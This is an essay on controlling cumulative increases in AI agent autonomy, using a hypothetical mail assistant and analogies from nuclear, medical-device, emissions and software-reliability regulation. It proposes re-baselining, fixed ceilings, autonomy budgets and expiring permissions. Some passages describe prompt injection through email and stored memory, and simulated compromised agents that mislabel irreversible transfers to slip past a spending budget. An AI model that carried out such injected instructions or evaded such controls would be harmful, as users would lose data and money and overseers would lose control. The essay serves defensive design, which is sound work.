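The hip implant, the mesh and the MAX are well known because they failed, so they can show how a series of comparisons misses a danger, but they cannot be used to estimate how often that happens or how often AI agents will fail. The AI medical devices are not a good guide to the failure rate of AI agents either, since most help to interpret images and do not act on their own.

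The difficulty of testing combined changes is a weaker excuse for an AI developer than for a device maker. DePuy would have needed to follow patients for months or years to learn what its combination of features did. The developer of the mail assistant can run all of version 8 through thousands of simulated tasks before release, although this would still miss harms that depend on months of stored notes or on users becoming less attentive over time.

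Device makers and Boeing also faced more outside scrutiny than most AI developers do. The FDA and the FAA relied heavily on what companies told them, but they could refuse approval. National registries then tracked the results of hip implants, regardless of the manufacturers' wishes. The developer of a general assistant usually conducts the release review itself and holds most of the data on what happens after release.

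The last-cleared-device rule would be easy to write into a policy for AI, but to apply it, a developer would have to identify the last version it assessed as a whole. For many assistants, there may be no such version.

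## Reviewing the whole system against a fixed reference

A developer that has never assessed its assistant as a whole can start with the current version. Re-baselining means assessing the whole current system from scratch and making the result the new reference.

Nuclear operators in many countries review each modification when they make it, and about every ten years they also review the whole plant. *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) is the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to the practice. A draft replacement, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, gives several reasons for the ten-year interval. One is that the cumulative effects of modifications may by then have made the plant less safe, or its safety documents harder to use.

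The draft divides the work into 14 factors, including the plant's design, its actual condition, its procedures and its staff. The operator then combines the findings in a global assessment. Reviewers judge the plant against current safety standards, so an old plant can fall short even if nobody has modified it.

### A procedure in five steps

For an AI product, the procedure could work as follows.

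1. Choose the reference. This is normally the last version that reviewers assessed as a whole, as in the FDA's rule for modified devices. If there isn't one, the developer can rerun the oldest version it has kept.
2. List every change since then. Schnurr sorts changes to AI systems into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards and the arrangements for human oversight. The list should also include users' settings and saved rules, and a creeping-change workshop could help find changes that no log records. Beside each earlier approval, reviewers should note what it assumed and whether that is still true.
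3. Test the system as people now run it, with the modes they use, months of stored notes and a realistic level of attention. Run the reference version on the same tests.
4. Judge the result against an absolute limit. The reviewers should include people who approved none of the earlier changes.
5. Record the new reference, including the configuration, the results and the assumptions behind the decision. Keep a copy that can still run.

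In the third step, an average failure rate can hide a configuration that exceeds the limit. Suppose 70% of the mail assistant's sessions use auto-approval and fail 10% of the time, while the rest use permission prompts and fail 2% of the time. The overall rate is 7.6%, which would satisfy a limit of 8%, even though the rate with auto-approval is above it. The limit should therefore apply to each common configuration separately.

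### What should trigger a review

Suppose the mail assistant gains one feature a month and its failure rate rises by a quarter each time. The table shows when four possible triggers would first require a full review.

| Trigger | First review | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Six months have passed | Version 6 | A rapid series of changes between reviews |
| The developer has made four changes | Version 4 | The size of each change, and anything users change themselves |
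| The measured failure rate has risen by half | Version 2 | Harms that the tests don't cover |
| The assistant begins to run unattended | Version 4 | Gradual change that never crosses the boundary |

A time limit is the hardest to avoid because nobody has to judge whether a change matters. It also covers unannounced changes, such as users paying less attention to prompts. But by version 6, the failure rate would be almost four times its original level.

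Scheduling reviews by the number of changes suits a product that ships often, but a developer could delay a review by merging several features into one release. The developer should count increases in autonomy instead of releases.

A measured change in behaviour is the most direct sign of trouble, if the tests are good. With 500 runs per version, though, chance could easily hide a 50% increase in the failure rate. The failure rate also doesn't measure how much each failure costs. Version 8 added the ability to make purchases, which could make the same mistakes much more expensive.

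The wording of a named boundary affects when it triggers a review. Version 4 runs at night but waits for the user before acting, so a boundary at "sending without approval" would not trigger a review until version 5.

Each trigger covers some of the others' gaps, so a developer should use all four and review the system as soon as any one applies. The IAEA draft also advises against tying the review interval to refuelling cycles, even if the operator periodically replaces whole reactor modules. AI developers have a similar reason not to wait for a new model before reviewing the system, because the rest of it keeps changing in the meantime.

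### A ceiling at twice the original rate

Suppose version 0 fails 4% of the time, and the developer sets a ceiling of 8%, twice that rate. Every change in the table below would pass a rule that lets each release raise the previous release's failure rate by up to 25%.

| Version | Failure rate | 25% relative rule | 8% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | Approve | Approve |
| 2 | 6.3% | Approve | Approve |
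| 3 | 7.8% | Approve | Approve |
| 4 | 9.8% | Approve | Stop |

The fourth change is no worse than the others in relative terms, but the ceiling stops it because the first three have used almost all the available room. The developer can still ship it after making the product safer. If the developer first cuts version 3's failure rate by 18%, to 6.4%, the fourth change will raise the rate by a quarter, to exactly 8%.

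The developer also needs a rule that accounts for chance in the test results. With 500 test runs, version 4's measured rate would exceed the 8% ceiling about nine times in ten, but version 3's would also exceed it about four times in ten, even though its true rate is just below the ceiling. If the developer instead stops a release only when its measured rate is above the ceiling by a statistically significant margin, it will stop version 4 only about a third of the time. For a given number of runs, delaying fewer acceptable releases means shipping more that exceed the ceiling, though more runs would reduce both errors.

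Re-baselining can undo the ceiling's effect if the ceiling moves with the reference, because this amounts to a rolling baseline with fewer but larger steps. Suppose the developer reviews version 3, makes it the new reference and again allows twice the reference rate. The ceiling rises to 15.6%, and versions 4, 5 and 6 all pass. Doing the same at version 6 raises the ceiling to 30.5%, so versions 7 and 8 also pass.

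The reference and the limit therefore need separate rules. The reference can move after each full review, because reviewers need a recent version to work out which changes caused a problem. The limit should stay at 8% unless someone with the authority to accept more risk decides to raise it and records why.

### Safety cases that change with the system

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why a system should be acceptably safe for a given purpose, and backs each step with evidence. It can include reasons for thinking the system safe that a single failure rate cannot represent. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Developers are supposed to begin the safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system.

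A common format for a safety case has three parts: claims, arguments and evidence. For version 3 of the mail assistant, the claim might be that the assistant won't send private files to strangers. The argument would be that users confirm every message and usually notice a wrong recipient. The evidence might be a study in which users refused most of the bad drafts.

Version 5 invalidates that argument, because some messages now go out unread. In an ordinary document, the claim would stand until someone reread it. A dynamic safety case links each claim to the facts it depends on, so changing one of those facts flags the claim for review.

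*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with the idea. It adds that the early research did not explain how to define the monitors, connect them to the safety case or respond to a warning. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires safety performance indicators, measurements that can show when a claim no longer holds. For the mail assistant, one indicator could be the share of bad drafts that users refuse. If it fell from 87% to 55%, the system would flag the claim about private files even without a new release.

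In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed using dynamic safety cases for frontier AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as a partly automated way to revise a safety case as the system changes. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. *ACCESS* (2024) describes software that rechecks selected parts of a robot's safety case during operation. The software reports whether the argument still holds but does not take control of the robot.

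Such a system can flag only the claims and links that someone thought to include. If nobody wrote a claim about stored notes, the system will not react when a note starts carrying a stranger's instruction from one session to the next. Dynamic safety cases are therefore more useful for deciding when to hold a full review, and where to begin, than for replacing one.

They can also use the wrong baseline. Lee and colleagues offer a template for updates that tests whether the new version is significantly worse than the "prior version or alternative system". All eight of the mail assistant's changes could pass that test with 500 runs each. The template also requires safety indicators to stay within limits set in advance, and this is the part that could stop the risk from accumulating.

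There is little evidence from practice. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (January 2025) noted that frontier AI companies had yet to publish a safety case. Lee and colleagues later tried their method on a government system in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score each bid for a contract. In a test on 200 synthetic bids, scores were inconsistent 2.8% of the time with one human and one AI reviewer, and 3.0% of the time with two humans. The agreed limit was 5%.

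If each bid counted once, the difference between the two rates is less than half a bid, so the trial doesn't show that the AI improved consistency. The trial also assessed only one version, so it didn't test how well a safety case keeps up with changes. No published trial appears to have followed an AI product's safety case through a series of real updates.

Feakins and colleagues criticise many AI safety cases for focusing on deployment and arguing that a system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the argument. If a product keeps changing, a safety case that starts from scratch at each release would have much the same weakness as a release review.

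### The cost of reviewing weekly releases

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents, proposes recertifying a deployment after any change to its resources, model, prompts or rules. For the mail assistant, testing the 13 configurations that cover every three-way combination of features takes 6,500 runs. If the assistant shipped a new release every week, testing each one this way would take 338,000 runs a year.

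A developer could instead run the full set each quarter and use 500 runs each week to test only the complete product. Together, these tests would take 52,000 runs a year. The weekly test would catch a rapid rise towards the ceiling, and the quarterly one would check for harmful combinations. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) suggest a similar division for medical AI, in which experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and an automated procedure approves updates in between.

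That answers the objection for automated tests, but much of a full review still needs people to find out how customers use the product and to judge harms that have no simple score. Frequent assessments can also leave too little time for thorough ones, as Anthropic found with its original three-month interval. A developer may need to do the human review less often than the tests and accept finding some problems later.

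### References that go out of date

As a product improves, its first version becomes too easy for updates to beat. Feng, Emerson and Simon tested this in simulations of a medical classifier, software that decides whether a patient has a disease. They measured its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). To be approved, an update had to be better than the version it was compared with on at least one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

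In one simulation, the proposed updates gradually got worse. In another, they improved at first, then alternated between getting worse and better. The table shows the classifier's average sensitivity at the end.

| What each update had to match | Worsening updates | Mixed updates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting sensitivity, for comparison | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The version in use | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
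| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the version in use let the classifier's performance drift downwards in the first simulation. Comparing updates with the first version prevented most of that drift, but in the second simulation it let the classifier lose much of its earlier improvement. Comparing updates with every approved version, with a correction for repeated testing, did well in both simulations but was slower to approve good updates. When every update was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under this rule, compared with 77.1% under the rule that used only the current version.

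The method should also work for the mail assistant's existing tasks, if the developer keeps the old versions or their results. It doesn't help with new capabilities such as making purchases, because no earlier version had them. An absolute limit on unauthorised payments would cover purchases, but someone has to set that limit without past results to show whether it is too generous.

### Reviewers who approve what already exists

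A full review may simply endorse a product that people already use, as the Nimrod's safety case did after the aircraft had flown for 30 years. The safety case missed the main dangers. It had taken almost four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) called for independence and a "questioning culture", in which people ask for proof and someone is willing to be awkward. He also wanted the armed forces to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their authors would look for danger instead of defending a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases but rejected them.

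Using outsiders is not enough by itself. The ministry had outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturer. Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, which deals with one source of bias. A developer could also give its reviewers a version with a serious fault planted in it to see whether they find it.

A limit set before the review gives reviewers less room to excuse an existing product. This works well for a failure rate, but less well for questions such as whether an assistant should hold a user's payment details. Reviewers also know that removing a feature will upset its users, which biases them toward keeping it. Using independent reviewers and fixed limits reduces this bias, but no available evidence shows by how much.

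### When the surrounding risks change

A product can become more dangerous even if it doesn't change. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that developers have to keep revisiting their assumptions because threats, AI capabilities and the benefits of deployment all shift over time.

Statistical protection against gradual decline can also fail. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the earlier method controls errors only if the data keep the same statistical pattern. In a simulation by Feng, Emerson and Simon in which the ranking of versions kept changing, the rule that compared updates with every approved version averaged 68.7% specificity, while keeping the first version would have given 71.1%.

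Rerunning the reference version under current conditions helps separate the causes of a rise in failures. Suppose version 0 originally failed 4% of the time but now fails 6%, because attackers have become better at hiding instructions in email. If version 3 fails 7.8% of the time, the better attacks account for two percentage points of the rise and the product's changes for 1.8. If reviewers compared only today's results, version 3 would look just 30% worse than version 0, even though its failure rate is close to the 8% ceiling.

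The ceiling may also need to change. If criminals become much better at deceiving people, an assistant that fails 9% of the time could be safer than a person handling the same mail alone, in which case refusing to release it would leave users worse off. The developer should be able to raise the ceiling for this reason, but only in a decision separate from the release review, with evidence about how users fare without the assistant. A developer that raises the ceiling whenever the world gets more dangerous will have a rolling baseline again. Rerunning old versions can show how much the risk has changed, but not how much risk people should accept.

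## Autonomy budgets and expiry dates

Once people have decided how much risk to accept, a developer can set an autonomy budget, which is a fixed total of permitted autonomy or risk that each increment partly uses up. Unlike a simple ceiling, a budget shows how much of the total each change would use, so a team that wants a new feature can see what it would have to give up. Regulators and engineers already use similar budgets for nuclear plants, factories and online services.

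### Limits on added risk at nuclear plants

US nuclear operators sometimes ask to change the terms of their licences, for example to test certain valves less often. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had guidance on such requests since 1998. The current version of its Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), limits how much a change may raise the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core.

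| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, normally without asking for the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A change must also meet limits ten times stricter for accidents that would release radioactive material before emergency measures could protect people nearby.

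These limits are absolute, so the permitted step doesn't grow as a plant gets riskier. A plant that starts at 5 in 100,000 could make four increases of 1 in 100,000 and stay below the limit on the total. It could also make about 50 increases of just under 1 in 1,000,000, and the NRC does not normally ask for the total for increases that small. The guide therefore asks operators to track accumulated changes. The plant's risk model should include earlier changes, and the operator must report the effect of any submitted changes that the model still leaves out. According to the NRC, tracking also helps an operator show that it does not use its risk model just to "systematically increase risk".

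Operators may submit several changes together, but they must assess each change separately and all of them as a group. They should not offset a higher risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a lower risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake.

The guide is voluntary, and the NRC treats its numbers as approximate. The guide also excludes changes that plants can make without NRC approval. AI developers usually need no outside approval for a new feature, so a budget with the same exemption would miss most of their changes.

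### Adding up emissions over five years

Factories can also grow through a series of small expansions. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* (2020), a large plant needs a permit before it makes a "major modification". As EPA (2025) explains, the test has two steps:

1. The plant works out whether the project would cause a significant increase in emissions. For nitrogen oxides, that means at least 40 tons a year.
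2. If it would, the plant adds in its other recent increases and decreases, going back to five years before construction starts. It needs the permit only if the net increase is also significant.

Suppose a new boiler would emit 60 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the plant shut down a 30-ton boiler three years ago. The net increase is 30 tons, so the plant doesn't need this permit. The shutdown counts only if the reduction is enforceable and regulators have not already relied on it to issue another permit that is still in force. The reduction must also matter about as much for public health as the increase.

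Because of the order of the steps, a plant that adds 39 tons every year never reaches the second step, although it adds 195 tons in five years. EPA has a separate "project aggregation" policy for deciding when to treat separate projects as one, which it revisited in *Final Action Project Aggregation*. An autonomy budget would avoid the problem by counting every change, however small.

Since 2020, plants have also been able to count a project's own reductions in the first step. Environmental groups objected that companies could bundle unrelated work into one project to avoid a permit. The court's opinion, *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (FindLaw), describes how the owner of the Cumberland coal plant in Tennessee avoided a permit for new gas turbines by counting future reductions from units it had not yet retired. The old and new units can run together in the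 meantime. The court upheld the rule on July 28, 2026, according to ALL4's *Good News on New Source Review*. An AI developer could exploit the same weakness by launching a feature now and promising to remove another permission next year.

### Stopping releases when errors use up the budget

Software reliability teams set error budgets, which count failures that have already happened. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a sample policy from Google for an online game. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, the error budget is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million requests.

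When failures over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all releases except urgent fixes and security patches until the service meets its target again. Any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written analysis and at least one top-priority fix. Stopping releases is reasonable because changes cause roughly 70% of the outages, according to Thurgood.

Google Cloud (2018) calls a release freeze a drastic last resort and suggests that teams first agree to spend more time on reliability. In another policy it describes, engineers block releases only when the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the cause.

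An error budget suits failures that are frequent, minor and easy to count. It is less suitable for an assistant that might leak a private file, because the team would learn about the harm only after it happened. Freezing new features also leaves existing ones running, so an AI developer that exceeded its budget would need to restore some permission prompts as well.

### What an AI budget could count

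AI has no agreed unit of autonomy, whereas nuclear operators count accidents and factories count tons. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* noted in 2025 that the field lacked a standard way to measure autonomy. Four units are plausible.

| Unit | Main advantage | How a team could game it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended running time | Easy to log | Run many sub-agents at once | A faster model does more in an hour |
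| Reach of permissions | Reviewers can assess it before launch | Ask for one broad permission instead of several narrow ones | How often the agent uses each permission |
| Irreversible actions per week without approval | Covers what users cannot undo | Send one email to 500 people instead of 500 emails | A birthday greeting counts the same as a leaked contract |
| Expected harm | Compares different dangers on one scale | Assume that failures are rare or cheap | Harms that nobody foresaw or can put a price on |

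Expected harm is the best unit for choosing between features because it accounts for both how often something goes wrong and how much damage it does. It also rises when an agent takes more actions, even if the failure rate stays the same. However, it depends on estimates from the team that wants to ship the feature. A cap on irreversible actions is cruder, but software can enforce it while the agent runs. A developer could use expected harm to plan releases and the cap as a backstop.

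### A budget for the mail assistant

Suppose the mail assistant's developer allows expected losses of $50 per user per year. The figures in this table are invented, and each total covers the whole product at that version.

| Version | Change | Added expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original assistant | – | $2 |
| 1 | Memory | $2 | $4 |
| 2 | Web browsing | $3 | $7 |
| 3 | Write access | $8 | $15 |
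| 4 | Background runs | $1 | $16 |
| 5 | Saved approval rules | $12 | $28 |
| 6 | Automated check | $10 | $38 |
| 7 | Sub-agents | $6 | $44 |
| 8 | Purchases | $20 | $64 |

Purchases would put the product $14 over budget. The developer can make room by removing an earlier permission. Suppose the assistant can currently email people its user has never written to without asking first. If requiring approval for those emails cut expected losses by $16, the total including purchases would be $48. The assistant could then buy a train ticket while the user slept, but it would have to wait until the user was awake to approve an email to a stranger.

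The developer should restore those prompts before it launches purchases, to avoid a repeat of the overlap at Cumberland. It should also ask whether it is fair to offset more financial losses with fewer leaked messages, since the two harms may affect different people. A spending limit that cut the added loss from purchases to $6 would also keep the product within budget, without trading one kind of harm for another.

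A feature's price depends on the product's other features, so it can't come from a fixed list. In this example, the automated check might add only $4 to an assistant without memory or browsing. The other $6 reflects the chance that a stranger's instruction gets from a web page into memory and later causes the assistant to send an email nobody has read. The developer therefore has to reprice the whole product at each change.

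These estimates would be much less reliable than a nuclear operator's, because there appears to be no comparable record of losses caused by AI agents. A developer could base its first estimates on refunds, complaints and known incidents, and set aside part of the budget for harms it has missed.

### When many agents fail together

An average loss per user is a poor measure of the harm from a fault that affects everyone at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents working for one company. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company would tolerate losses of $250,000 in a day. A sudden price rise then gave all the agents a reason to buy at the same time.

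Individual limits alone allowed every order, and the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. Mohammadi's alternative was a shared account outside the agents' control. Before each purchase, the software reserved 52% of the price, an estimate of the loss left after refunds and other recovery in a bad case. It refused any purchase that would overdraw the account. With correct prices, losses stayed within the limit in every run.

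Simply halting the agents once losses reached the limit worked less well. When the system learned about losses late, they ended at 2.2 times the limit. This is a reason not to rely on an error budget alone when an agent's actions are hard to undo.

Mohammadi also tested ways to cheat. Splitting a large transfer into small ones gained an attacker nothing under the shared account, because the charge depended on the money at risk, not the number of transfers. Mislabelling was more effective, with losses exceeding the limit in 77% of runs when compromised agents passed off final transfers as refundable. The proposed defence is for trusted software to identify each action and apply the highest matching charge when it is unsure.

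The budget also failed when the losses were linked. The prices were based on the company recovering 75% of its money on average. When the event that triggered the purchases also cut recovery to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, even though the account still appeared within budget. Raising the prices helped only if the software detected the problem almost immediately.

Such links are plausible for the mail assistant because one newsletter with a hidden instruction could reach thousands of users on the same morning. Mohammadi analysed test records in which, on average, 84% of agents that encountered the same planted instruction took the same kind of outside action, although they were working on different tasks. A developer would therefore need a limit for the whole product as well as one per user.

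The shared account allowed all routine purchases before the rush but only 14% of those during it, and later purchases had to wait for the budget to refill. Letting people approve a limited number of exceptions restored 93% of the later activity. The software recorded these exceptions separately instead of raising the budget, so anyone could see how much extra risk the company had accepted.

### Budgets and certificates proposed for AI

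*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a simpler irreversibility budget for military AI agents. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (fully irreversible, such as authorising the release of a weapon). When the running total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent needs fresh human authorisation. Adding scores is easy to understand, but it has the same weakness with linked harms.

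*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a system, borrowed from insurance, that prices each action against a fixed safe alternative and allows it only if the remaining reserve covers the price. Otherwise the system chooses a less risky action or refers the decision upwards. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes budgeting for human attention as well as money and risk. This would help with permission prompts, because a product can run out of careful reviewers before money. Bhati says the idea still needs validation.

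Feng and colleagues propose limiting the level of autonomy instead of the amount of risk. A developer would give an outside body a working agent and evidence of how it interacts with users. After running its own tests, the body would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which that agent may operate in a given setting. New tools or a new setting could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

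Under this scheme, the mail assistant would probably need a new certificate for most of its eight changes. Feng and colleagues suggest faster renewal for minor updates, relying on a prior version's approval. That would save work but could bring back the rolling baseline, unless the certifier compared each update with the last version it had fully tested. A certificate also doesn't limit how much an agent does at its permitted level.

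Budgets are used in practice for nuclear plants, air pollution and software reliability. Mohammadi's version for AI agents has been tested only in simulation, and no commercial AI product appears to use any of these budgets or certificates. The closest existing feature may be the limit on blocked actions in Claude Code's auto mode. It works as a small budget for blocked attempts but does not count harmful actions that get through.

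### Permissions that expire

A budget limits the total, but it can leave an old permission in place indefinitely. A sunset clause ends a permission on a set date unless someone renews it. This shifts the burden of proof to people who want to keep a feature, so people who want to withdraw it no longer have to show that it is dangerous.

Legislatures have used sunset clauses for decades, with mixed results. In 1974 Britain adopted anti-terrorism powers that would lapse within months unless Parliament renewed them. Parliament kept renewing or replacing them until it passed a permanent law in 2000. In 2001 the US Congress set expiry dates for 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020.

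Legislatures sometimes let a law expire, as Congress did in 2004 with the US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons. An expiry date can therefore remove a protection, so AI developers should put expiry dates on permissions and not on safeguards. Well-known cases like these can't show how often renewal becomes routine. Frequent renewal also doesn't prove that a sunset clause has failed, since some of the laws may have deserved to continue.

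Expiring permissions in software are a closer model. Since version 11, released in 2020, Google's Android phone system has been able to withdraw sensitive permissions from apps that people have not used for a few months, though users can turn this off for individual apps. Microsoft lets organisations give administrators powerful access for a few hours at a time and require them to state a reason or get approval. These systems show that expiry is practical, but not how much harm it prevents.

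Android's approach would need adjusting for an AI agent. An assistant that runs every night never looks unused, even if its owner stopped reading its reports months ago. The expiry period should therefore run from the last time a person reviewed the permission, not the last time the agent used it.

Renewal requests can also become another prompt that people approve without reading. Requests would be more useful if they were rare and included a record of past use, such as how many messages the assistant had sent under a saved rule and how many the user had later corrected. If the user doesn't respond, the assistant should go back to asking before each action, so that the rest of the product keeps working.

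The developer's own approval can expire too. The developer might approve unattended purchases for a year, then have reviewers who did not build the feature decide whether to renew the approval, using current loss figures. This decision would fit naturally into a periodic review of the whole system. Users who depend on the feature will press for renewal even if the developer announced the expiry date at launch.

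### What developers could build now, and what it would cost

Developers could already make saved "do not ask again" rules expire after 90 days. If a user has eight such rules and takes 30 seconds to review each one, reviewing them all four times a year would take 16 minutes. The five minutes of daily prompts in the earlier example would add up to about 30 hours a year.

Developers could also cap the number of irreversible actions an assistant may take each week without approval, at least for actions that are easy to identify, such as sending email or making payments. Suppose the cap is 50 and a user's assistant normally sends 70 messages a week. The user would have to approve 20 of them, which would take about seven minutes. The delay could matter more than the time spent approving, because an urgent message might wait overnight. Employers could set lower caps for their own staff if developers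 provided the controls.

An error budget for autonomy is also feasible if a developer already measures how often its assistant does something a user would have refused. If that rate exceeded a set limit, the developer would stop adding autonomy and restore some approval prompts. Users would get some features later, and the developer might lose customers to less cautious rivals.

A budget based on expected harm will take longer because it needs reliable data on losses. Developers could start collecting this data, and insurers or regulators could combine it across companies. Autonomy certificates would also need independent testers and agreed methods, and developers would probably pass some of the cost of testing on to customers.
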